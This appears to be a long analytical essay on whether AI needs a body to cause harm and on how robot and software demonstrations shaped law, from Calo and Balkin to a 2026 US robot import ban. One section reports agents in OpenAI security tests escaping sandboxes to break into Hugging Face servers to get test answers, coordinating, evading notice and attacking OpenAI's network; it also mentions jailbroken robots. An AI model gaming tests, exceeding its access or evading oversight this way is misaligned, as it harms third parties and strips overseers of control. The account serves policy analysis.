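A program produces text, code and images, and somebody or something else has to act on them before anyone gets hurt. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) defines a robot as something that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera can do the first two to some degree, but it "does not act upon the world", because giving people information doesn't change anything directly.

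Calo was defining robots, not arguing that laptops are harmless. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) come closer to that argument in *Embodied AI*, a policy paper on AI with a body. They write that AI without a body can also cause harm, "but not directly in the physical world". If so, people could avoid physical harm by refusing to do what a program suggests and by keeping it away from dangerous machines.

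A separate argument is that people can shut an AI down because somebody owns the chips and controls the electricity it runs on. METR assessed AI agents inside four leading companies in February and March 2026. According to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without its developer's permission, but could not have made them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

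### Acting through other people's machines

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replied to Calo that the danger comes from a system being programmable and interacting with its surroundings, rather than from its body. A laptop also has a body, and can break someone's toe if it falls. Software meets Balkin's two conditions as much as robots do, and algorithms could already lock gates, turn on appliances, trade securities, and threaten or defraud people.

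Each of these lets a program have physical effects without a body of its own. A program that controls a gate can use the gate's motor. A program with money can pay for physical work, and one that can persuade people can get them to do it. Calo partly agreed. He imagined a room in which a projected figure talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit, and thought it would be "somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts on the world.

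Both sides can accept that a program needs some hardware or some person to cause physical harm. They disagree about whether it can gain access to things nobody meant to give it. If it can't, its makers can control the danger by choosing what to connect it to. Otherwise, the danger depends on everything it can reach over a network.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The tests ran in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to be isolated from each other and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were impossible by accident, and that agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company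 that hosts AI models and datasets.

Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face believed the agents were after the answers to the test and said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

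The break-in answers the disputed question as far as computers are concerned. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet entirely, but they gained use of another company's machines.

Their numbers and their messages both helped, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that an attack has to get past three barriers, and that a single agent has a 10 percent chance of passing each. An agent working alone gets through all three with a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If 700 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is

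1 − (1 − 0.001)⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

If the agents share what they learn, only one of them has to find a way past each barrier for the rest to follow. When each of 700 agents has a 10% chance of solving a given barrier, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷⁰⁰, which is practically 1, so the attack is almost certain to succeed. Real barriers don't fit this calculation exactly, but METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they probably could not have reached alone.

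This episode largely didn't test the other routes on Balkin's list. The damage was to computers and data, and the investigators' accounts describe no attempt to hire people or operate physical machinery. METR found that some agents acted as recruiters and convinced other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test. That is weak evidence about whether they could persuade a person to do something dangerous.

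OpenAI had also removed some safeguards for the tests, so the same models would have been more restricted in a public product. But Anthropic and Meta have said that their models hacked real systems during testing too, Axios reports.

### Whether the off switch worked

The agents were part of OpenAI's own test runs, so OpenAI could stop them by stopping the runs. OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation show how long OpenAI took to do that.

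| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to agents in a security test and advise that stopping the test isn't required. |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes testing, and agents soon start exchanging messages again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
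| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own research network. |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI begins to stop the test runs. |

If an AI does damage at a steady rate *r*, the total damage before a shutdown is

*r* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

An off switch shortens only the last of these. OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days after the break-in started, and 22 days after its staff looked at related activity and let it continue. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), the agents also passed their work to two later generations of agents, which went undetected for weeks.

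The episode is consistent with METR's earlier finding that agents could not withstand a determined shutdown, but it shows that that finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, the bill would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow down their models. OpenAI already had that ability in July, but to use it, the company would have needed to notice what the agents were doing and understand how serious it was.

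A body can make it easier to notice that an AI is doing something dangerous. People could see Anthropic's robot dog charging at a glass door, for example, and stop it, whereas they may not know when software needs to be switched off. But a robot can break someone's arm before anybody reaches the stop button.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Bonta argues it is "hardly a stretch" to think that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in a future incident.

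Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, according to Xinhua. An OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack. OpenAI describes an alert from its own monitoring, while Bonta writes that the company claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these claims.

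Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The attack required both a careless company and a capable AI, though some readers may take Bonta to mean that only the company was the problem. A working sandbox would have contained the models, but the same careless test would have harmed nobody if the models had been bad at hacking.

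The lawsuit is some evidence against the fear-of-bodies hypothesis. A state attorney general has called a company a public nuisance, meaning a threat to the community's shared rights, because of what its software did without a body. He acted only after an attack, though, so the case doesn't show that officials would have taken the danger seriously beforehand.

### What a body adds

Robots were killing people long before they had modern AI. In 1979, an industrial robot struck and killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The Ford robot had nothing like the intelligence of a language model. It was dangerous because its heavy arm moved without sensing people.

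It is harder to tell whether AI is making robots more dangerous. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries rose after AI-controlled robots arrived, but they don't give figures. Injuries could have risen just because there were more robots. If a company doubled its robots and injuries went up by half, injuries per robot would have fallen by 25 percent. A fair comparison would need injuries per hour of work or per kilometre driven, and the same figures for people doing the same job.

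Some accidents happen because a robot doesn't understand its surroundings. The paper's example is a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. If a chatbot made the same reasoning error, it would give a bad answer that a person could ignore, but the robot would break the glass.

People can also misuse robots deliberately. Language models are vulnerable to jailbreaking, which means using a cleverly worded request to get around their safety training. Perlo and colleagues report that researchers have shown the same weakness in commercial robot dogs and driving assistants built on such models, so an attacker might get one to run into somebody. Perlo and colleagues also expect robots to become targets for AI-generated cyberattacks. If they are right, each new robot will be another machine that hostile software could use to cause physical harm, and the dangers of robots and software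 will increase together.

Surveillance is a third danger. Unlike a fixed security camera, a home robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room and can record how people behave over months. European data protection law assumes that an identifiable organisation controls the data and that people have some way to object, but it is unclear how a passer-by would opt out of being filmed by a robot in the street. The law also gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions, but this right is hard to apply during a physical confrontation with a robot guard.

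Existing rules cover some of this. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company is legally liable while a car is driving itself. The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires safety testing for many kinds of robot and bars them from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". That limit suits a welding arm better than a household humanoid, which is marketed as able to go anywhere in the home and learn new chores. Perlo and colleagues found no adequate process for certifying such a robot as safe, and found it unclear which regulator should do so. China has begun setting standards for humanoid robots. A committee under its industry ministry released a set in February 2026, which Liu (2026) cites in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*.

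Some of the gaps that Perlo and colleagues identify are less serious than others. They call two European rules on accident records contradictory because one requires companies to keep certain safety data for a year and the other for at least six months, but a company that keeps everything for a year would comply with both. They also acknowledge that many risks from robots are extensions of risks from software, and that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term.

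### Whether bodies deserve their own law

The dispute between Calo and Balkin was about what courts and legislatures should do. Calo started from two ways American law had protected the software industry. In the early days of computing, courts limited what people could recover for purely financial losses, so hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and destroyed a manuscript. In 1996, Congress protected internet platforms from most liability for what their users post. Both decisions helped the industry grow and were easier to defend because only information was at stake.

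Calo argued that robots would upset this bargain. Robots run on the same unpredictable code, written by many people, as computers do, but their errors can physically injure people, and courts already allow people to sue when bad software injures them. He identified two other features that set robots apart, "emergence" (useful behaviour that nobody programmed or predicted) and "social valence" (people's tendency to treat robots as if they were alive). He concluded that robotics should be a distinct field of law.

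Balkin agreed that unpredictable behaviour was a problem, but not that physical injury was an essential feature of the technology. He argued that physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had chosen to limit liability for other kinds of harm. He added that what seems essential about a technology changes as people find new uses for it. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. He warned that drawing too sharp a line between robots and other AI could lead lawyers to neglect harms such as the collapse of a securities market.

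He also expected the boundary between robots and AI to blur, and so far he has been right. A law that applied only to robots would cover GPT-6 Astra when it moves an arm but not when it breaks into a network. The lawsuit against OpenAI also raises the problem he considered central, which is how to hold people responsible for what an unpredictable system does. He thought such cases would strain the legal idea of foreseeability, because a developer may know that something will go wrong without knowing what. Bonta argues that OpenAI had enough warning.

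But Calo was right that AI with a body needs some rules of its own. Limits on how hard a robot may grip, or a requirement for a stop button within reach, would be meaningless for a chatbot. The two positions are compatible if the law ties each rule to the harm it is meant to prevent. Rules about force and movement would apply to anything that moves, and rules about testing dangerous models in isolation would apply whether or not the model controls a robot.

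### Mistakes and reasonable disagreements

The events of July disproved the beliefs that software can affect only what its owners have connected it to and that a company will always switch off an AI before it does damage. The deaths of Williams and Herzberg disproved the opposite belief, that robots are a distraction and only software needs safety rules. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can take over other people's computers. That is one step towards some disasters but far from completing them, so the attack did not prove that AI can kill large numbers of people without robots.

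Many other disagreements come from a lack of evidence. Suppose household robots injure 100 people a year, and software has some chance of causing a disaster that injures a million. If that chance is one in 1,000 each year, software would injure an average of 1,000 people a year, ten times as many as the robots. If it is one in 100,000, software would injure an average of ten, a tenth as many as the robots. Nobody has measured this chance, so two well-informed people can disagree about which is more dangerous without either making an obvious error.

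Even people who agree on the size of the risks may have different priorities. Some care most about preventing a disaster that society could not recover from, however unlikely it is. Others put more weight on injuries that are happening now, or on risks to people who never agreed to take them, such as a child whose parents buy a robot. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but won't have a robot with cameras in the bedroom may understand both machines well and just value privacy.

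To find out what people get wrong, and not just what they prefer, pollsters could ask whether an AI without a body could break into another company's computers without being told to.

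## Robot demonstrations and lawmaking

On 2 June 2026, eight Chinese humanoid robots danced on *America's Got Talent*, one of the most popular television shows in the United States. The next day, three members of Congress introduced a bill that could keep such robots out of the country, and eight weeks after the broadcast the government banned imports of new foreign-made models. The dance may have alarmed lawmakers and officials, but checking that requires a test that also works for older cases, which people have explained in much the same way.

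### A test for whether a demonstration mattered

The test for each case is whether the demonstration came before officials drafted the rule, whether lawmakers or official documents cite the demonstration, and whether other causes would have produced the rule without it.

A demonstration caused a rule if the rule probably wouldn't exist without it. It sped up the rule if the rule would otherwise have come later, and only accompanied it if the rule would have come at about the same time anyway.

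Order can rule a demonstration out, but it does little to rule one in, because robot shows are so common. Suppose that widely seen ones happen at random, about once a month. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given bill is

1 − *e*⁻¹ ≈ 0.63

So nearly two-thirds of bills would follow a robot show within a month even if no lawmaker ever watched one.

Citations are better evidence but still imperfect, because a politician may mention a vivid performance to sell a bill that was already written, or may be swayed by a video and never admit it. The question about other causes matters most and is the hardest to answer, since that requires knowing what would have happened without the demonstration.

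### Google's cars in Nevada and California

Google revealed in October 2010 that it had been testing self-driving cars on public roads, with a person behind the wheel. By the following spring, it had a lobbyist working in Nevada. In June 2011, Governor Brian Sandoval signed Assembly Bill 511, the first American state law to authorise autonomous vehicles. The law required the motor vehicle department to write rules for them.

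Sandoval took a publicised ride in one of Google's cars in July, after he had signed the law, so the ride can't have caused it. Earlier private rides for other officials are more likely to have had an influence, but their effect would be hard to separate from that of the lobbying that came with them. A company with working cars wanted legal certainty and Nevada wanted the business, which was probably enough to get the law passed.

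A later demonstration in Nevada did have a direct legal effect. In May 2012 the department gave Google the first licence to test autonomous cars there, after officials had ridden along on a trial drive. The rules required the trial, so unlike most robot videos, this demonstration was a test the car had to pass.

The order of events in California fits better with the idea that demonstrations influence lawmaking. State senator Alex Padilla introduced Senate Bill 1298 in early 2012 and rode in one of Google's cars while promoting it. In September, Governor Jerry Brown rode in another to Google's headquarters, where he signed the bill. Both houses had already voted by then, so only Padilla's ride could have influenced the legislature.

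Legislators did not mention a ride in the law. They wrote in its findings that California neither prohibited nor specifically regulated autonomous vehicles, and that they wanted to encourage development while setting safety rules. Google's cars were already driving in the state without such rules, which was a good reason to legislate even for someone who had never ridden in one. Nevada and Florida had also passed similar laws first. California would almost certainly have done so within a few years even without the rides, but they gave the bill's supporters something to show doubtful colleagues and the press, and may well have sped up its passage.

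The rides may have led lawmakers to overrate the cars, since one trip on a familiar route is weak evidence of what a car can do elsewhere. At the signing, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, eight years after the signing. But the law was cautious, even if some legislators who voted for it were far too optimistic about the technology. It required a licensed driver in the seat during tests and $5 million in insurance or a similar guarantee, and companies needed further approval before they could offer the cars to the public.

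### "Electronic persons" and the robot Sophia

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the European Commission to consider several ways of deciding who should pay when a robot causes damage. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons". The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed the status.

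No particular demonstration prompted the European Parliament's resolution on robotics. The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group in January 2015, and Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg member in charge, published a draft in May 2016. The preamble mentions Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and rising sales of robots, but no robot demonstrations.

Overestimating robots could still have played a part. In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics objected to the idea in an open letter to the Commission, the most explicit expert statement that polished robots had misled a legislature. They wrote that the idea rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", which they blamed on science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements".

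The signatories were giving an opinion about why politicians voted as they did, and they had no evidence from the politicians themselves. Supporters of the idea compared it to the legal personality of companies. Nobody thinks a company is intelligent, but it can own assets and pay damages, and they argued that a robot backed by an insurance fund could do the same. A politician could accept that argument without overestimating robots. However, Parliament reserved the status for the most sophisticated robots and mentioned cases in which they make autonomous decisions, so it seems to have thought that a robot's abilities mattered. The signatories were probably right about some of the votes and wrong about others.

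The resolution is also relevant to the fear-of-bodies hypothesis because its proposed definition of a smart robot required at least some physical support, which left out software that acts only online. By October 2020 Parliament had changed its approach. Its new liability proposals covered AI systems with and without bodies, and it declared that none of them had legal personality.

In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia declared Sophia, a talking robot with a lifelike face made by Hanson Robotics, a citizen. People often mention Sophia together with electronic persons for this reason, but the citizenship had no part in the resolution, which had passed eight months earlier. Hanson had introduced Sophia to the public in early 2016, when the working group was already a year old. The experts who complained in 2018 of sensational announcements may have had the citizenship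 in mind. It is also not a good example of a demonstration producing a law, because the announcement was itself part of the demonstration and it was never clear what rights came with it.

### A film in Geneva and a robot dog in New York

"Slaughterbots", a short film released in November 2017, begins with a product launch. An executive shows an applauding audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the head of a dummy. Swarms of the drones later kill politicians and students. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, made the film with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley. The demonstration was fictional, so it could mislead viewers only about the future.

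Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued that governments had little reason to mass-produce such weapons to kill civilians and could defend against them. Russell and his co-authors replied that the components already existed and would be easier to combine than Scharre thought.

Campaigners for a ban showed the film in Geneva during the first formal United Nations meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons. The film made the subject much better known, but it didn't bring about the talks. Governments had agreed in December 2016 to hold the meeting, after three years of informal talks. In 2019 the countries involved adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

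The New York police robot dog had a clearer effect. The department leased Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and called it Digidog. In February 2021 a video showed it at the scene of a home invasion in the Bronx, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez criticised the police for sending it into a low-income neighbourhood. Another video, from a Manhattan public housing building, spread in April. Later that month the department ended its lease of about $94,000 months early. John Miller, a deputy commissioner, explained that the robot had become a target for people arguing about race and surveillance.

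The videos came first, and a senior official named the reaction to them as the reason. Other pressures included anger about police budgets after the 2020 protests and the city council's demands for records of the contract, but these don't seem to have been enough by themselves. The department had used remote-controlled robots on tracks since the 1970s for jobs such as handling bombs, and it kept those. They had not provoked the response that a machine walking like an animal through an apartment building did.

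This is good evidence that a robot's appearance can change what officials do, but it doesn't show a demonstration causing a law. The police were using Spot for work, not demonstrating it, and they cancelled a contract without any change in the law. The critics also objected mostly to surveillance and spending, and a person can object to both without overrating the robot. The effect didn't last, either. In April 2023 a new mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the police would buy two of the robots, which looked much as they had in 2021, for $750,000.

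### The dancing robots and two bills in Congress

The robots on *America's Got Talent* were G1 humanoids from Unitree, a Hangzhou company. They performed with Wu Yufei, a dancer from Sichuan, and all four judges voted to send them to the next round. Chow (2026), in *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them*, reports that the studio audience gave them a standing ovation and that the previous season averaged nearly six million viewers an episode. The analysts Chow spoke to saw a growing gap between the public and lawmakers, and thought the broadcast might help Americans accept Chinese robots. A studio audience isn't a representative sample of the public, but if the act affected opinion, it probably made a ban on the robots less popular.

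The GUARD Act, the bill of 3 June, was not a response to the show. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026) is stamped the morning of 28 May, five days before the broadcast. The file's metadata include the date 27 March, so congressional staff had probably been working on the bill for more than two months.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had been pursuing Unitree for longer than that. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026), he and his co-sponsors justified the bill by citing backdoors that spies could use, state subsidies that let Chinese firms undercut American ones, and links to the Chinese military. The announcement also mentions a 2025 letter in which every member of the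 committee asked the administration to restrict Unitree. The committee's *Trojan Horse Tech* adds that Unitree's robot dogs were already in use in American prisons and military settings, and neither document relies on a robot performance to make its case.

The other bill, the American Security Robotics Act, is older still. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced it on 26 March to stop the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by foreign adversaries. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026) gives data theft and remote hijacking as the main reasons. It also makes a brief claim about ability, that the AI behind the robots is "rapidly advancing".

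A different show, at Lunar New Year in February, did come before both bills. Chinese humanoids danced and performed martial arts in unison, and the video went viral. The Fox News opinion article *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen on two battery-powered* calls the performance "a warning" and predicts that within ten years virtually every American home and workplace could have a humanoid able to learn almost any task. This is a good example of the mistake Brooks described, since a synchronised dance is poor evidence that a robot can cook or care for an aging parent.

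But the article appeared after Cotton and Schumer had introduced their bill, so it is evidence of how supporters argued for the bill, not of the bill's origin. It warns that blunt bans would hurt American robot makers, which still depend on Chinese motors and magnets, and it doesn't call for the ban that followed.

Concern about spying does not easily explain why the GUARD Act covers only robots that move on two or four limbs. A robot on wheels with the same cameras, microphones and internet connection could send the same recordings to China, but the bill would not cover it. The sponsors may have found humanoids and robot dogs more alarming, as the fear-of-bodies hypothesis suggests, but the text also fits two other explanations, that they were targeting the products Unitree sells or a market that was still small enough to protect.

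### What witnesses told Congress

Some people did cite demonstrations to lawmakers, including Jason Fiorillo, the chief lawyer of Boston Dynamics, who appeared before a House subcommittee on 30 June. *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (2026) mentions armed robots in a Chinese military parade, a half-marathon in which a humanoid beat the human world record, an Olympics-style robot competition, and videos of humanoids "training to fight in hand-to-hand combat". The article it cites for the videos is about a humanoid robot fight night, so the testimony used a fighting show as evidence of military potential.

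Fiorillo used the half-marathon and the games mainly to show how strongly the Chinese government backs its robot industry. A race is fairly good evidence of that, whether or not it shows that the robots are useful. He told Congress that Chinese robots were less reliable, less safe and less fully equipped than his own company's, and complained that university laboratories bought them anyway because they were cheap and "good enough". His company competes with Unitree, so he had reason to criticize its products. Still, he would hardly have described Chinese robots this way if he had wanted to frighten lawmakers with their skill.

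At another hearing in July, Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for makers of uncrewed vehicles, made the most direct argument about robots' bodies. He said a hacked laptop can leak data, but a hacked robot can also "move, surveil, and act physically" inside a factory or a power plant. His other warnings would apply equally to products that don't move. According to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026), he said that China was following the plan it had used to dominate the drone market, and that a ban would get harder as Americans bought more Chinese robots.

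### The import ban of July 2026

Congress hadn't passed the GUARD Act when the executive branch acted. On 28 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on that list can't get approval. The ban affects only new models (FCC, 2026). Shops can still sell models the agency approved earlier, owners can keep using theirs, and the federal government's own purchases are unaffected.

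The FCC was acting on the judgment of other agencies. By law it must list equipment that national security agencies determine poses an unacceptable risk, and a group of agencies convened by the White House had sent it that determination the day before. According to the FCC's public notice (2026), the agencies found two risks. One is a "supply chain vulnerability" that could disrupt the economy and national security. The other is a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure and people's safety, since attackers could take control of robots remotely or use them to watch Americans.

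The determination backs the second ground with actual security failures. The law firm K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes three of them:

- In April 2025 researchers reported what may have been a pre-installed back door in foreign robot dogs, which gave remote access to their cameras and full control.
- In September 2025 an exploit that reportedly affected Unitree robots let an attacker take over one machine and scan for others nearby.
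- In early 2026 a flaw in household robots exposed live video, sound and maps of homes worldwide.

None of these was a performance, and the FCC's notice and fact sheet mention no dance, race or television show either.

The broad definition covers robots that move over the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms) including any docking station, and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. An FCC spokesperson confirmed that it includes robot vacuum cleaners, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters to protect US AI* (2026).

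| New foreign-made machine | Does the robot ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Humanoid or robot dog | Yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner or lawn mower above the weight limit | Yes |
| Pavement delivery robot | Yes |
| Fixed robot arm in a factory | No |
| Surgical robot | No |
| Self-driving car | No |
| Flying drone | No, an earlier ban covers it |

These lines have little to do with how capable a machine is. A fixed arm is exempt even though it can do warehouse picking, which got Epoch AI's top grade, while a simple vacuum cleaner that moves around the living room is not exempt.

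Whether a robot counts as foreign doesn't depend on its ability either. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of the cost of its parts. If the parts of an American-assembled robot cost $10,000, it passes with $6,600 of American parts and fails with $6,400. Parts from allied countries don't count toward the threshold, so the ban applies to a Japanese robot as well as a Chinese one.

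### Whether perceived ability played any part

The agencies made a second determination on the same day, about power inverters, which convert direct current into alternating current so that solar panels and batteries can feed the electricity grid. They gave almost the same two grounds as for robots, a weak supply chain and the risk that someone could misuse the devices over a network. Inverters do not draw applause at demonstrations. The FCC had already listed foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign internet routers in March 2026. The list also includes a product with no physical body, antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

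If the government is willing to ban routers and inverters for these reasons, it could have banned robots without being impressed by them. The timing also fits a programme that was already under way. The router listing came 91 days after the drone listing, and the robot listing came 127 days after the router listing, so there is no sign that a television show in June sped up the process.

Economic motives would also have been enough to produce the US ban on foreign-made humanoid robots. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to the Associated Press' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Foreign companies can apply for an exemption, but they have to state how many people they will hire in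 the United States and how much factory space they will add, according to Sidley. Applicants don't have to answer any questions about security, according to The Decoder, which relays a report in The Verge. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* considers the ban mainly a security measure but welcomes the protected market it creates for American manufacturers.

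Perceived ability still enters the official reasoning in two places. The determination opens with the administration's AI Action Plan, which names robotics as an essential next-generation technology, and it notes that armies increasingly use ground robots and robot dogs for resupply and attack. These are claims about what robots can do, or soon will. Moolenaar makes a similar claim in the Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots from* (2026), where he welcomes the ban and says that robots will probably be in American homes and workplaces one day. Someone who expected robots to stay useless would have no reason to worry about depending on China for them. But predicting that robots will eventually be useful is not an obvious mistake, and people can make that prediction without seeing a robot dance.

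Ability also affects how much damage a hijacked robot could do:

expected harm = chance of hijacking × (harm from spying + harm from movement)

Only the last term depends on what the robot can do with its body. Suppose an official puts the harm from spying at 8 and the harm from movement at 2. If a slick video leads the official to double the movement figure, the total rises from 10 to 12. If the two figures were swapped, the total would rise from 10 to 18. The inclusion of vacuum cleaners suggests that officials gave spying a lot of weight, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can map a bedroom but can do little else there.

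Robot demonstrations therefore seem to have played a small role at most. They probably made it easier to interest lawmakers and newspapers in Unitree, and they may have influenced when the government turned to robots after drones and routers, but they don't explain why it was going through these products one after another.

The ban still offers some support for the fear-of-bodies hypothesis. Sidley calls it the most consequential measure yet aimed at the hardware side of AI, and points out that federal policy on AI models has otherwise leaned towards deregulation. The contrast is real, but fear of bodies isn't necessarily the reason for it. The FCC already had the legal power to keep out foreign devices that need its approval, and that power covers robots with Wi-Fi chips but not language models.

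### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the evidence that a demonstration, or at least the sight of a robot, changed what officials did.

| Case | Did it come first? | Did officials cite it? | Were other causes enough? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York police dog, 2021 | Yes | Yes, they cited the reaction to it | Probably not | Caused the withdrawal, which was not a law |
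| California's car law, 2012 | Yes, for Padilla's ride | Not in the law, but its backers publicised the rides | Yes, but perhaps later | Probably sped it up |
| US import ban, 2026 | Yes | Not among the stated grounds | Yes | Accompanied it |
| American Security Robotics Act and GUARD Act, 2026 | The Lunar New Year show did; the television act did not | Not in the sponsors' announcements | Yes | Accompanied them |
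| Nevada's car law, 2011 | No, for the governor's ride | Not as a reason for the law | Yes | Accompanied it |
| "Slaughterbots", 2017 | No, governments had already scheduled the talks | Campaigners used it | Yes | Accompanied the talks |
| "Electronic persons", 2017 | No particular demonstration | The resolution refers to fiction instead | Yes | No demonstration to credit |
| Sophia's citizenship, 2017 | No, it came after the resolution | No | Yes | No effect on the resolution |

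The order of the middle rows is debatable. Nevada would move up if records showed that legislators rode in Google's cars before they voted. The 2026 ban would move up if the agencies' earlier drafts turned out to cover only humanoids and robot dogs, or if their internal messages showed that a viral video had led them to take up robots ahead of some other device.

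## Software demonstrations and lawmaking

Robots can dance on television, but a program that finds flaws in other programs gives an audience little to watch. If lawmakers respond mainly to what they can see, they are likely to be slow to act on software. The three questions about the robot cases, on timing, citation and other causes, also apply to software.

### Google Duplex and California's bot law

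On 8 May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of a program called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. Its speech included "um" and "ah", and the people who answered apparently didn't know they were talking to software. Fortune (2018) reported that the demonstration impressed many people and outraged many others. That September, California enacted the first American law requiring some bots to disclose that they aren't human, though the timing alone doesn't establish that Duplex led to the law.

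The demonstration could not have prompted the bill. State senator Robert Hertzberg introduced it on 5 February, three months before the demonstration, according to the action history of the California Legislature's *Bots* (2018). By May, one Senate committee had approved it and a second had scheduled a hearing.

Hertzberg was worried about fake accounts on social media. Capitol Weekly reported that at a hearing in April he talked about companies that inflate celebrities' followings and about bots in elections. Researchers had estimated that between 9 and 15 percent of active Twitter accounts were bots, and American investigators had identified a Russian "troll farm" the year before. Hertzberg did use one demonstration, a Twitter bot that his own office created and that retweeted legislative hearings and posts about the bill (Eaves, 2018, *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a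 bot*).

Legislators amended the bill three times after the Duplex demonstration, so Duplex could still have influenced the wording, but the final law was narrower than the March version. The March version applied to anyone who used a bot online to mislead people about whether it was human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018). The final law covers only bots that deceive people to sell them something or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an "automated online account", as the law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) explains, so it probably doesn't cover a phone call from Duplex, although legislators alarmed by Duplex would have had good reason to include phone calls.

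The demonstration led Google to promise, two days later, that it would build disclosure into Duplex. By late June the program was introducing itself as an automated booking service.

The Duplex demonstration may also have given people too high an opinion of the software. In 2019 Google told the New York Times that people placed about a quarter of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 percent of the rest. The program therefore completed about 64 percent of calls by itself (0.75 × 0.85), but someone who heard the recordings might have assumed it handled every call alone. As with a robot video, the audience could judge only from the examples the company showed.

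### ChatGPT and the European Union's AI Act

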